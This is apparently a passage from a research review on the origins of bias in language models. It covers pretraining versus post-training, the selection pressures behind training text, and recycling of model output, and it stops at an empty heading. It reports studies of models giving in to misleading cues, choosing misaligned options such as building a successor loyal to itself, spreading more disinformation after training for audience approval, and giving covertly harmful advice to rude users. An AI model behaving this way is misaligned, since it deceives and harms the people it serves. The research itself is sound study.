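In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model towards its maker's side, which for the Western models meant away from China. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Seven families are too few to establish a general rule. If each were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Qwen was the only Chinese chat model that clearly favoured China in absolute terms.

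Bladon and Bent call six of the base models near-neutral, but these models scored between −0.73 and −0.15, and a score of −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. They set aside the seventh, GLM 4, because its base version behaved as if it had already been trained on instructions. They acknowledge that base models may have preferences that the test does not bring out, and that they cannot tell which part of post-training caused the shifts or whether any company intended them.

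The size of Qwen's preference also depends on the test. When the researchers let Qwen write out its reasoning before answering, its choices split almost evenly between China and the other country, although its probabilities still leaned towards China.

However, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) found that models favoured Western countries over the Global South both before and after instruction tuning. It extended the earlier name-swapping test of politicians to countries and companies, using sentences whose wording already settled the answer. For example, a country whose funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification" is not credible, whichever country it is. The average size of the bias fell from 0.432 to 0.346 after instruction tuning, but the effect size for this fall is tiny (0.086). The paper also gives the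 same two numbers for how much results varied between languages, so one pair may be a mistake. Still, the bias kept the same direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training creates geopolitical bias in general.

### What post-training can introduce

The clearest case of a bias that appears in post-training is the tendency to follow misleading hints. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's suggestion, a set of wrongly answered examples or a fake earlier reply by the model. It measured how often a model that knew the right answer switched to the cued answer. For OLMo 2, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which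 a model learns to imitate example answers.

In four of the five model families, the base version rarely gave in to the cues. To check whether these base models represented the cues internally without acting on them, the researchers tried to predict from a base model's internal activity which questions the chat version would get wrong. Adding the cue improved the predictions by only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

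Qwen 2.5 was the exception: its base version gave in more often than its chat version. Alibaba had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned chatbot behavior before post-training began. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation. If they are right, comparing base and chat models will not always separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

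#### Changing the post-training data

Comparing a base model with its chat version shows when a bias appears, and changing the training data can also show what caused it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 3 base model on two sets of example answers. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Since the base model was the same, the difference must come from the fine-tuning data.

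Bhatia and colleagues found that later preference training usually changed stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to take similar positions. However, one method raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 27 points.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the balance of opinions more precisely. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers, and fine-tuned three base models on 11 mixtures of the groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's. On questions the training data covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. Always picking the most probable answer would be enough to cause this, but the pattern remained when the researchers used the probabilities of all the answers. When the models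 reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the mixture in the data.

Earlier post-training also affected the result. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced opinions could remove an existing preference. Direct preference optimization on balanced data left most of it in place, and shifting an extreme preference required data that clearly favoured the other side.

These experiments show that post-training data can give a model opinions or change its existing ones. They do not measure how much this happens in commercial models, whose developers may include few opinions in their example answers.

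### Three ways to reconcile the results

#### Different biases have different origins

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Stereotypes depend on which words occur together, and a huge corpus contains plenty of evidence about that. Example conversations give a model more opportunity to learn how to treat users, including whether to give in to their suggestions. In support of this distinction, Liu and colleagues found that changing a model's opinions did not change its scores on three tests of social bias in any consistent way.

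This explains why stereotypes and susceptibility to cues develop so differently during training, but it cannot be the full explanation. Bladon and Bent tested attitudes to countries, as did Elbouanani and colleagues, but the two teams disagree about what post-training does.

#### Pretraining supplies associations and post-training affects their expression

A model could learn an association in pretraining but express it strongly only after post-training. The best evidence comes from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and Google's T5, each on both its own instruction data and the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

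On one measure of that tendency, which runs from −1 to 1, the base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of OLMo still scored negative and most versions of T5 positive, which suggests that the direction of the bias depended more on the base model than on the data. Someone who compared only the scores before and after the original fine-tuning would have attributed the bias to the data. Qwen's jump from −0.15 to +2.91 could have a similar explanation, which Bladon and Bent's comparison cannot rule out.

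Across all 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. But the grouping was loose, scoring 0.10 by base model and 0.03 by fine-tuning data on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups. The two base models also differ in design, not only in corpus. The main experiment used a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation and may change a model less, although the researchers found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

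Pretraining and post-training both shaped gender bias in Olmo 3's stories about workers. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.8 times after preference training and 3.1 times after the final stage. If a base model made a worker female half the time, odds 3.1 times as high would raise that to 76%. But the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted, so post-training changed the overall share of women more than the differences between occupations.

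The fine-tuning examples don't explain this rise. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. The base model needed a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the first jump but not the later increases.

On this view, Yahia and colleagues and Ceron and colleagues mostly measured the pattern, which pretraining sets, while Bladon and Bent measured the level, which post-training can change a lot. This view explains more of the results than the others do. It explains the bias from misleading cues less well, since Gupta and colleagues found little sign of that bias inside most base models.

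#### Tests work less well on base models

A base model may also look neutral because it does not really answer the question. In English, Mistral's base model gave the answers "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.04%, which makes its score almost meaningless. Qwen's base model gave them 99.8%, so it had at least learned the format.

A model can choose a letter without using the content of the question. Yahia and colleagues found that the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular letters during pretraining. As a result, a multiple-choice test could show almost no bias even though the same models clearly preferred stereotypes when the researchers compared sentence probabilities. Bladon and Bent averaged over both orders of the countries, which cancels out any tendency to choose "A", but a model that ignored the story would still score zero and appear neutral.

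This problem is less serious for the study of misleading cues, because Gupta and colleagues counted only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. Bladon and Bent could run a similar check by giving the base models incidents in which one country is plainly at fault. If a base model could not identify that country, they could not infer its view of China from its answers.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

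Itzhak and colleagues' swap would test Qwen's preference much better than another comparison of base and chat models. Researchers would fine-tune the base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 on each of two datasets. One would be Alibaba's post-training data. The other would contain ordinary instructions and multiple-choice questions but nothing about countries or politics, to teach the test's format without teaching an opinion.

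| Source of the preference for China | Qwen base with neutral data | Llama base with Alibaba's data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's pretraining | Favours China | Does not |
| Alibaba's post-training data | Does not | Favours China |
| Only the two together | Does not | Does not |

Outsiders cannot run the whole experiment because Alibaba has not released enough detail about Qwen's post-training, but they could fine-tune the base model on neutral data. If the fine-tuned model favoured China, the preference must have existed before post-training, and the original test failed to detect it. Researchers would need to repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases changed considerably from one seed to another. They could also have the base model continue news stories about disputes between countries to see whether it already expresses the preference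 in its ordinary writing.

A further experiment could vary the pretraining text while keeping the model's design the same. Waight and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment with Chinese state media suggests that a bias from pretraining text can survive short post-training. Repeating their experiment with full commercial-style post-training would show how much of such a bias normally reaches users.

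## Whether a model can take on the pressures that shaped its text

Much of the text in a corpus was written, or stayed easy to find, because it attracted clicks, sales, votes or someone's approval. The claim that a model trained on such text learns the features that made it successful is mostly right. The claim that the model will itself seek clicks and approval is much stronger and needs separate evidence.

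### The argument, premise by premise

The modest claim rests on three premises:

1. Much text exists, or spread, because it won attention, sales, votes or approval.
2. Winning texts differ systematically from losing ones, so this selection leaves regularities in the text.
3. A model that predicts text well learns its regularities.

If all three hold, the model's output will resemble text that won.

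The first premise is true of advertisements, bestsellers and scripted news that needs a government's approval. It is less true of manuals, court records and most of social media. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong et al., 2025) drew on a million Twitter posts, of which only about 3% had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. A dataset that includes everything therefore also includes text that failed to win attention or approval.

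The second premise holds only where the text affects the outcome. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained models on records of what audiences did. Their best models usually identified, from the wording alone, which of two headlines had drawn more clicks, but their predictions of how long people watched short videos were right only about 56% of the time, not far above chance. If a video's text is such a weak predictor of how long people will watch it, training on the text of the most-watched videos can't teach a model much about holding attention.

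The third premise follows from the way pretraining works, at least for regularities that are common enough to learn.

The stronger conclusion, that the model itself pursues clicks, votes or approval, needs a fourth premise, which is that learning to predict text written for some purpose gives the model that purpose. Pretraining doesn't guarantee this. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the next token, so when the next headline in the corpus is a dull one that nobody clicked, the model does best by predicting it. No reader sees the model's output during pretraining, so no reader's reaction can change its parameters. Such a goal could still arise as a by-product, but someone would have to show that it does.

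### Four relations between a model and a pressure

People who say that a model has "absorbed" the pressures behind its text could mean any of four things.

| Relation to the pressure | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing its products | The model writes text like the text that won | Its ordinary output shares the winners' features |
| Representing it | The model has information about what wins and can use it | Its output changes in the right way when a prompt asks it to win over an audience |
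| Being trained under it | The model's own output wins or loses, and training favours what won | A record of how the developers trained it |
| Having it as a goal | The model chooses whatever would win, without being asked | It drops its usual style on learning that the style loses |

Knowing what sold newspapers, wanting to sell them, and writing in a style that sold them don't always occur together. A historian may know exactly what sold newspapers in 1900 without wanting to sell one. A columnist may write in a style that once sold newspapers and not know why it did.

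### A model trained only on winning headlines

Suppose a developer trains a model only on headlines that beat the alternatives in tests on readers. The American site Upworthy ran such tests. Its editors wrote several headlines for an article, and the site showed them to different visitors and counted the clicks. *LOLA* (2024) reports 32,487 tests, with an average of 4.37 headlines per article in the headline tests.

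The model would certainly reproduce the winners' style. But it could not work out from the winners alone what made them win, because a feature's share among the winners depends on how often editors used it as well as on how readers responded:

share among winners ∝ (share among headlines written) × (chance of winning)

Suppose a third of the winning headlines are questions. Editors may have written a third of all headlines as questions, and readers had no preference. Or editors may have written half of them as questions, and questions were half as likely to win as other headlines. The winners would look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the model would need the losing headlines or some other source of information about readers.

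Jung and An show how much it helps to train a model on losing headlines as well as winning ones. They tested Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba base model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines, each pair written for the same article. When asked which headline it would click, the model picked the actual winner 53.7% of the time. After training on the click counts of earlier headlines, including the losers, it picked the winner 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, reached 72.1% without this training. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% after training on the click counts.

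The untrained Qwen model also tended to pick headlines with a question mark, although they lost more often than headlines without one. This test doesn't quite match the thought experiment, because nobody knows how many of Upworthy's published winners were in the model's training data. Opus's score also shows that a large model can represent quite a lot about what readers click without special training, though Opus's training data may have included the test results. Still, the smaller model had evidently learned very little from web text about which headlines won.

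After training on clicks, the Qwen model represented well the pressure to attract them, but it had not been trained under that pressure, because its training rewarded it only for predicting clicks.

In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a scorer to recognise headlines that drew many comments, then used its scores to reward a headline generator built on an older kind of model. Human judges found 60.8% of the generator's headlines sensational. When the researchers rewarded only sensationalism, the generator produced unnatural phrases that scored well, so they had to balance that reward by also training it to imitate ordinary headlines. These results do not show that the generator had clicks as a goal. One could test for such a goal by training a more capable model in the same way, telling it that its next readers hate sensational headlines, and seeing whether it changes its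 style without being asked.

### A model trained only on the moves of chess winners

Chess seems to be a better case for the stronger conclusion because the winner of a game was nearly always trying to win, though winners can also be lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four, to illustrate this problem. The first player can always win by playing carefully to the end. They can also try stacking four pieces in the right-hand column, which works only if the opponent, who occasionally overlooks that column, fails to block them.

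Suppose players try the two plans equally often, the careful plan always works, and the gamble works one time in ten. The gamble then appears in one of every eleven winning games. A model that copies the winners perfectly would gamble in one of every eleven games and lose nine out of ten of those games, while a player trying to win would never gamble.

Playing chess well doesn't prove that a model has a goal, either. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict chess transcripts and found that it could sometimes outplay every player in its data. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which favours the most probable move. If different players make different mistakes, the most common move in a position is often a good one, and a model that always picks it avoids most of the mistakes.

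There is also evidence that chess models play worse than they can when weaker play fits the game. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a small model trained only to predict the next character in records of 16 million online games, won and lost alike. The model developed an internal estimate of how skilled the players were. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a model with random parameters.

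Karvonen then altered that activity to resemble the activity during games between strong players. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against a weak chess program rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the usual starting position, it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. The gain may have been larger after random moves because they look like the work of bad players, which led the unaltered model to predict more bad moves. The model represented skill, but a system trying to win would not play badly just because the opening had been bad.

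### Whether predicting a writer means thinking like one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has argued that predicting text is harder than producing it. Someone writing a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, can choose the primes first and multiply them. A model predicting the list in order gets the product first and has to factor it. Similarly, people make errors without trying, but predicting which error a person will make requires knowledge about that person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who accurately portrays someone's mistakes without being prone to them herself. By the same reasoning, a model could write like a demagogue without thinking like one or wanting votes.

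*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found something close to Yudkowsky's actress in Maia-2, a model that predicts the moves of human players with a given skill rating. In positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones, the researchers used classifiers like Karvonen's to detect 172 features of the position, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. Accuracy averaged about 96% and barely changed with the player's rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the information needed for the best move was already present when the model predicted the blunder.

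The main reply to Yudkowsky is that the loss function doesn't determine how a model predicts. Perfect prediction may require superhuman ability, but real models fall far short of perfection, so we can infer little about them from its difficulty. They also have limited computation, and the most efficient way to predict a systematic error may be to repeat the faulty steps of the person who makes it. Likewise, the most efficient way to predict a persuasive speech may be to choose words for their effect on the audience, as the speaker did. The model would then contain something like the speaker's aim while it continued the speech, but not necessarily while it wrote a recipe.

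Both sides could be right about different texts. Maia-2 is weak evidence about general language models because it plays only chess and its users state the player's rating, whereas a language model usually has to infer who is writing.

Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If this is correct, asking whether "the model" has taken on a pressure is too vague. What matters to users is whether the assistant has, since a model may be able to simulate thousands of attention-seekers without the assistant being one.

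### Adding documents about AI to a corpus

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a corpus says about AI affects how an assistant behaves. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved badly.

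The test consisted of 4,174 questions that each gave an AI assistant two options. One question, for example, asked whether it would build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The score is the percentage of misaligned answers, meaning those that went against the intentions of the people the system was supposed to serve. The researchers wrote documents about the situations in some of the questions but not the others, to see whether the effect would carry over to the rest.

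| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% seems partly due to rehearsal, since the researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents for each of those questions. The drop from 40% to 6% on the held-back questions is more impressive. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so it must have removed far more than stories about rogue AI.

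The effects weakened during post-training but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points before post-training to 25 after it. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one.

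Of the four relations, this is reproduction. The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and the added documents changed that prediction. This still matters because a model that writes the assistant's part will tend to do what it predicts the assistant would do. But two-option questions are very different from real tasks, and the researchers trained only one model per condition.

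The experiment also does not show that a model takes on the goals of the people who wrote its training text. A novelist may write about a murderous computer to sell books. If a model learned from the novel to predict that computers will be murderous, it would have picked up the novel's portrayal of AI, not the novelist's interest in sales.

#### Whether alarming stories fill the corpus

Some people who follow this research suspect that the popularity of alarming stories makes the problem worse. They argue that frightening claims about AI spread further than reassuring ones, so corpora contain too many of them and models learn to associate AI with danger.

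This is a hypothesis with three parts: alarming text about AI spreads further, text that spreads further takes up more of a filtered and deduplicated corpus, and the excess makes the finished assistant behave worse. Tice and colleagues provide evidence only on the third part, and it is mixed. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned answers. Adding bad examples throughout pretraining had little effect at first and no lasting harmful effect after post-training, but adding them only towards the end did more harm, some of which lasted. Testing the first two parts would require comparing the shares of alarming and reassuring documents about AI in an open corpus with their shares in everything people published on the subject.

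The essay *Writing For The AIs* argues that writers probably can't influence models much. On a sensitive subject such as religion, it says, companies' post-training will outweigh the opinions in the corpus, and a single essay would be a tiny share of the training text. The lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found is some evidence against the claim about post-training, although commercial post-training is more extensive than theirs. The claim about a single essay is better supported. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only near the end of pretraining, but that still took about 500 million tokens, as much text as several thousand novels.

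### Training on popular posts

Xing and colleagues come closer to testing the effects of selection for attention, because they chose their training text by how people had responded to it. They made two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from the Twitter sample, one of short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and one of long posts with none. They continued the pretraining of four chat models on one set or the other, then gave each model further instruction training.

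On a test of school science questions that called for step-by-step reasoning, a version of Llama 3 scored 77.2% without training on either set of posts, 72.1% after training on the unpopular posts, and 57.2% after training on the popular ones. Most of the mistakes came from answering without reasoning first. Using ten times as much instruction training narrowed the gap, but it remained large.

Short posts could teach a model to give short answers, so the researchers also selected posts by popularity alone. The gap was even larger, with scores of 54.1% after training on popular posts and 70.7% after training on unpopular ones. This supports the argument's second premise, since popular posts must differ from unpopular ones in ways that affect a model, but it doesn't show what the differences are.

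The paper also reports changes in personality. On a multiple-choice test, Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the popular posts. It also rose to 39.7 after training on long tweets that were unpopular, so popularity can't explain the whole increase. The narcissism scores are better evidence of an effect from the popular posts, because they rose from 33.5 to 47 with those posts and fell to 21.9 with the unpopular ones.

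The researchers measured abilities, safety and answers to personality questions, but not whether the models' own writing became more engaging, so the results don't show that the models began to seek attention. At most, the models reproduced features of popular posts, such as brevity. Researchers could test whether the writing became more engaging by asking both versions of a model to write posts on the same subjects and seeing which posts readers prefer.

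### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the models themselves competed. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. They wrote two versions of each, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. In the simpler of two methods, El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred.

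The table shows the results of the simpler training method. Training made the models somewhat more successful with the simulated audiences. Real people also preferred the sales pitches Llama wrote after training with the other method, choosing them over the originals in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). GPT-4o checked the texts for five kinds of harmful content.

| Share of texts containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
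|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, most of them only slightly. The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts under the second method, which also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The same method reduced Llama's disinformation rate from 7.78% to 5.53%.

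Of the three experiments, only this one trained models under the pressure. The simpler method uses the same loss as pretraining, but the model learns from its own winning texts. Training can therefore reinforce any trick the model tries, including ones that no human writer used. Preference training does something similar, with raters as the audience.

Selection doesn't fully explain the result for Qwen's posts. When an audience picks one of two texts, it can at most double the share of texts with a rare feature. If about 1.7% of the posts Qwen wrote for training contained disinformation, no more than 3.3% of the winners could have, yet the rate after training was 4.0%. Some of the excess may be chance, since the test covered 1,024 news articles and these percentages amount to a few dozen posts. Training may also have taught Qwen a more vivid and specific style that led it to invent details.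 In one example from the second method, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. Training another copy on the losing posts would show how much of the rise came from the audience's choices rather than from further training of any kind.

El and Zou found these increases even though they had told the models to be truthful. The instruction did not cancel the effect of training, but a habit would explain this as well as a goal would. Telling the trained models that their next audience checks facts and punishes exaggeration would help distinguish the two. A model with a habit of exaggerating would continue to do so, while one with approval as its goal would become more accurate.

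### Inherited story patterns

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Storyteller in the Model* that models inherit narrative patterns as well. People write to hold readers' attention, so their texts are full of heroes, villains, underdogs and conflicts that build to a resolution. Rigby and colleagues suggest that long conversations with models drift towards these patterns, for instance by turning against what the user asked for, like a plot twist.

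This is a hypothesis; the paper reviews other people's research, reports no experiment, and acknowledges that none of the studies it covers isolates the proposed mechanism. It also raises two good objections. Post-training changes models so much that it is hard to trace a chatbot's behaviour to the stories in its corpus, and much of the corpus is explanatory or technical writing with no plot. The paper states that one of its main predictions would be false if a classifier found no more heroes and villains late in long conversations than early on.

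In the closest experiment, *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who help others. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the conversations with rude users.

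In another test, the helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, although the helper never said so and still gave good advice about them. The model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks when offered a choice, even though no character in the stories had done this. The change went beyond copying surface features, and it is some evidence that a model can acquire a preference by reading about characters who have it. It therefore gives some support to a limited version of the missing premise.

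But these were the preferences of characters, not of authors or publishers. The models also picked up traits more readily from characters who resembled the assistant, such as polite and helpful ones. A corpus full of helpful people who badly want to be liked might therefore influence an assistant more than one full of ruthless advertisers, though nobody has tested this.

The stories in the experiment also had no real plot, so they can't show whether plots have an effect. To test this, Rigby and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one copy of a model on texts with classic story arcs and another on the same amount of text without them, then looking for differences in unrelated tasks.

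## What happens when model output becomes training data

Developers add some model output to training corpora on purpose, as the K2 Team did. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a model generates its own training examples, filters them and learns from them without continuous human supervision. Other model output gets in by accident, when people publish machine-written text and crawlers copy it. Both routes create a feedback loop, in which a model's output, or what people write under its influence, becomes later training data. A skew could grow, shrink or stay the same each time text goes round this loop.

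### How much web text is machine-written

The best current estimate, from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, is that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026, and corrected for the detectors' errors using labelled texts and pages from before ChatGPT. They found that the share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

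| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Sites ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Sites ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Best-connected sites (top 0.001%) | 11.6% |
| Least-connected sites (bottom 90%) | 27.5% |

These figures count pages, not words, so a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished counts in full. The correction is also imperfect. For 2019, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, the corrected estimate is still between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how well connected the sites are.

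Estimates for newly published pages can be much higher. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites made up mostly of machine-written text, cites a 2025 finding by the marketing software company Ahrefs that 74% of new pages contained some AI content. According to Visokay and colleagues, the marketing firm Graphite found that the AI share of new English-language articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. The AI share of all pages can still keep rising, because much of the web is older.

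The share of AI text in a filtered corpus could be higher or lower than 24%. Common Crawl's crawler favours well-connected sites, which have less AI text. But the DCLM quality classifier was trained partly on machine-generated answers, so it may score pages that resemble them more highly.

### Random loss

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separates two forces that act on recycled text. One is drift, or random loss. Suppose a model copies a corpus perfectly and then generates M tokens to replace it. If a word makes up a share p of the corpus, the probability that it is missing from the new text is

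(1 − p)^M

A word with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of being absent from a batch of 10,000 tokens. If it is absent, the next model is not trained on the word and, in Riis's basic model, can never generate it, so the loss is permanent.

But the word's expected share does not change. It is missing 37% of the time, appears once 37% of the time and appears at least twice 26% of the time, for an average of one appearance. If a corpus starts with a thousand such words, each generation will contain fewer of them, but the survivors will be more common on average.

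With 100,000 tokens, the chance of losing the word falls to about 1 in 22,000. Real corpora contain trillions of tokens, so drift is unlikely to remove an ordinary word. But a phrase that occurs once in a trillion tokens has the same 37% chance of vanishing from a trillion-token batch. Drift therefore mainly threatens obscure facts and unusual expressions. It has little effect on a skew between common words. If two words have an 88/12 split in a batch of 10,000 tokens, drift will typically move their shares by about 0.3 percentage points per generation, in either direction.

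Sampling at a low temperature does more damage because its effect compounds. If each model learns the distribution of its predecessor's output exactly and samples at a temperature of 0.5, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16 in the first generation's output, 97/3 in the second and 99.9/0.1 in the third.

### What publishers and filters keep

The other force is selection by publishers, search engines and filters, which determine what text stays in the public record. Riis shows that the result depends on what they select for. If they select only for resemblance to existing text, the corpus becomes shallow, meaning that a model that uses only a few preceding words can reproduce all its patterns. If they select for correctness, quality or novelty that such a model cannot achieve, some deeper structure survives.

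Each line of a bad mathematical proof can look plausible after the line before it, so recycling plausible text would gradually fill the corpus with invalid proofs. A proof checker prevents this by rejecting any proof that fails as a whole. But if people publish only finished proofs and working programs, later models have few failed attempts to learn from, much as readers of scientific journals see few null results.

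Riis's proofs about drift and selection concern n-gram models, which predict each token from a small, fixed number of preceding tokens. Riis does not claim that modern language models obey the same equations. In a demonstration using Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a model that predicted each word from the previous two was trained on its own output for ten generations. Rare word combinations vanished and the text became more generic. A filter that favoured passages the model could easily continue kept the model from running out of familiar combinations, but made the text more repetitive.

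### Iterated learning

Even without a filter, learners can push text in a particular direction. The theory of iterated learning, first developed to explain how human languages evolve, describes chains of learners in which each teaches the next. A learner hears sentences, infers which language produced them, and produces sentences for the next learner. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing anything. The prior covers everything that makes one language easier to learn than another.

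*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves that such a chain converges on the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of which language the first learner spoke.

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and the prior gives A a probability of 60%. Each learner hears one sentence, which points to the teacher's language 90% of the time. If the first teacher speaks B, the probability that the learner speaks A is 22% after one generation, 54% after five and 59% after ten. It never exceeds 60%, but it approaches that value because the prior influences every learner, while the first teacher's sentence enters the chain only once.

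The proof makes several assumptions:

- All learners have the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.
- They know how speakers produce sentences.
- Each learns only from the previous learner.
- Each picks a language at random, in proportion to its updated probability.
- The chain can eventually get from any language to any other.

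If learners always pick the most probable language, the result depends on how informative the sentences are. In the example, they would trust the sentence over the prior, and A and B would end up equally common. If each sentence were right only 55% of the time, every learner would pick A.

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to language models. They assume that each learner picks the most probable hypothesis, and argue that a long enough chain of learners settles on a hypothesis the prior favours, so a slight preference can become total. Griffiths and Kalish's analysis suggests that this convergence is less certain when the data are informative. A filter between generations can prevent it by ruling out unwanted hypotheses.

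Language models meet these assumptions only roughly. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. But they can still magnify a slight bias. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi and colleagues with 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks learned certain kinds of meaning for words like "all" and "most" more easily, and those meanings emerged over the generations from random starting points.

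For a language model, the prior includes what it learned before training on the recycled text. If every generation starts from the same base model and samples in proportion to probability, the theory predicts that the output will return to the base model's tendencies. Recycling would then enlarge a skew that is weaker in the text than in the base model, and shrink one that is stronger. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that giving each learner slightly more training data than the last is enough to keep the chain from losing what the original data taught.

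### Retraining on what users choose

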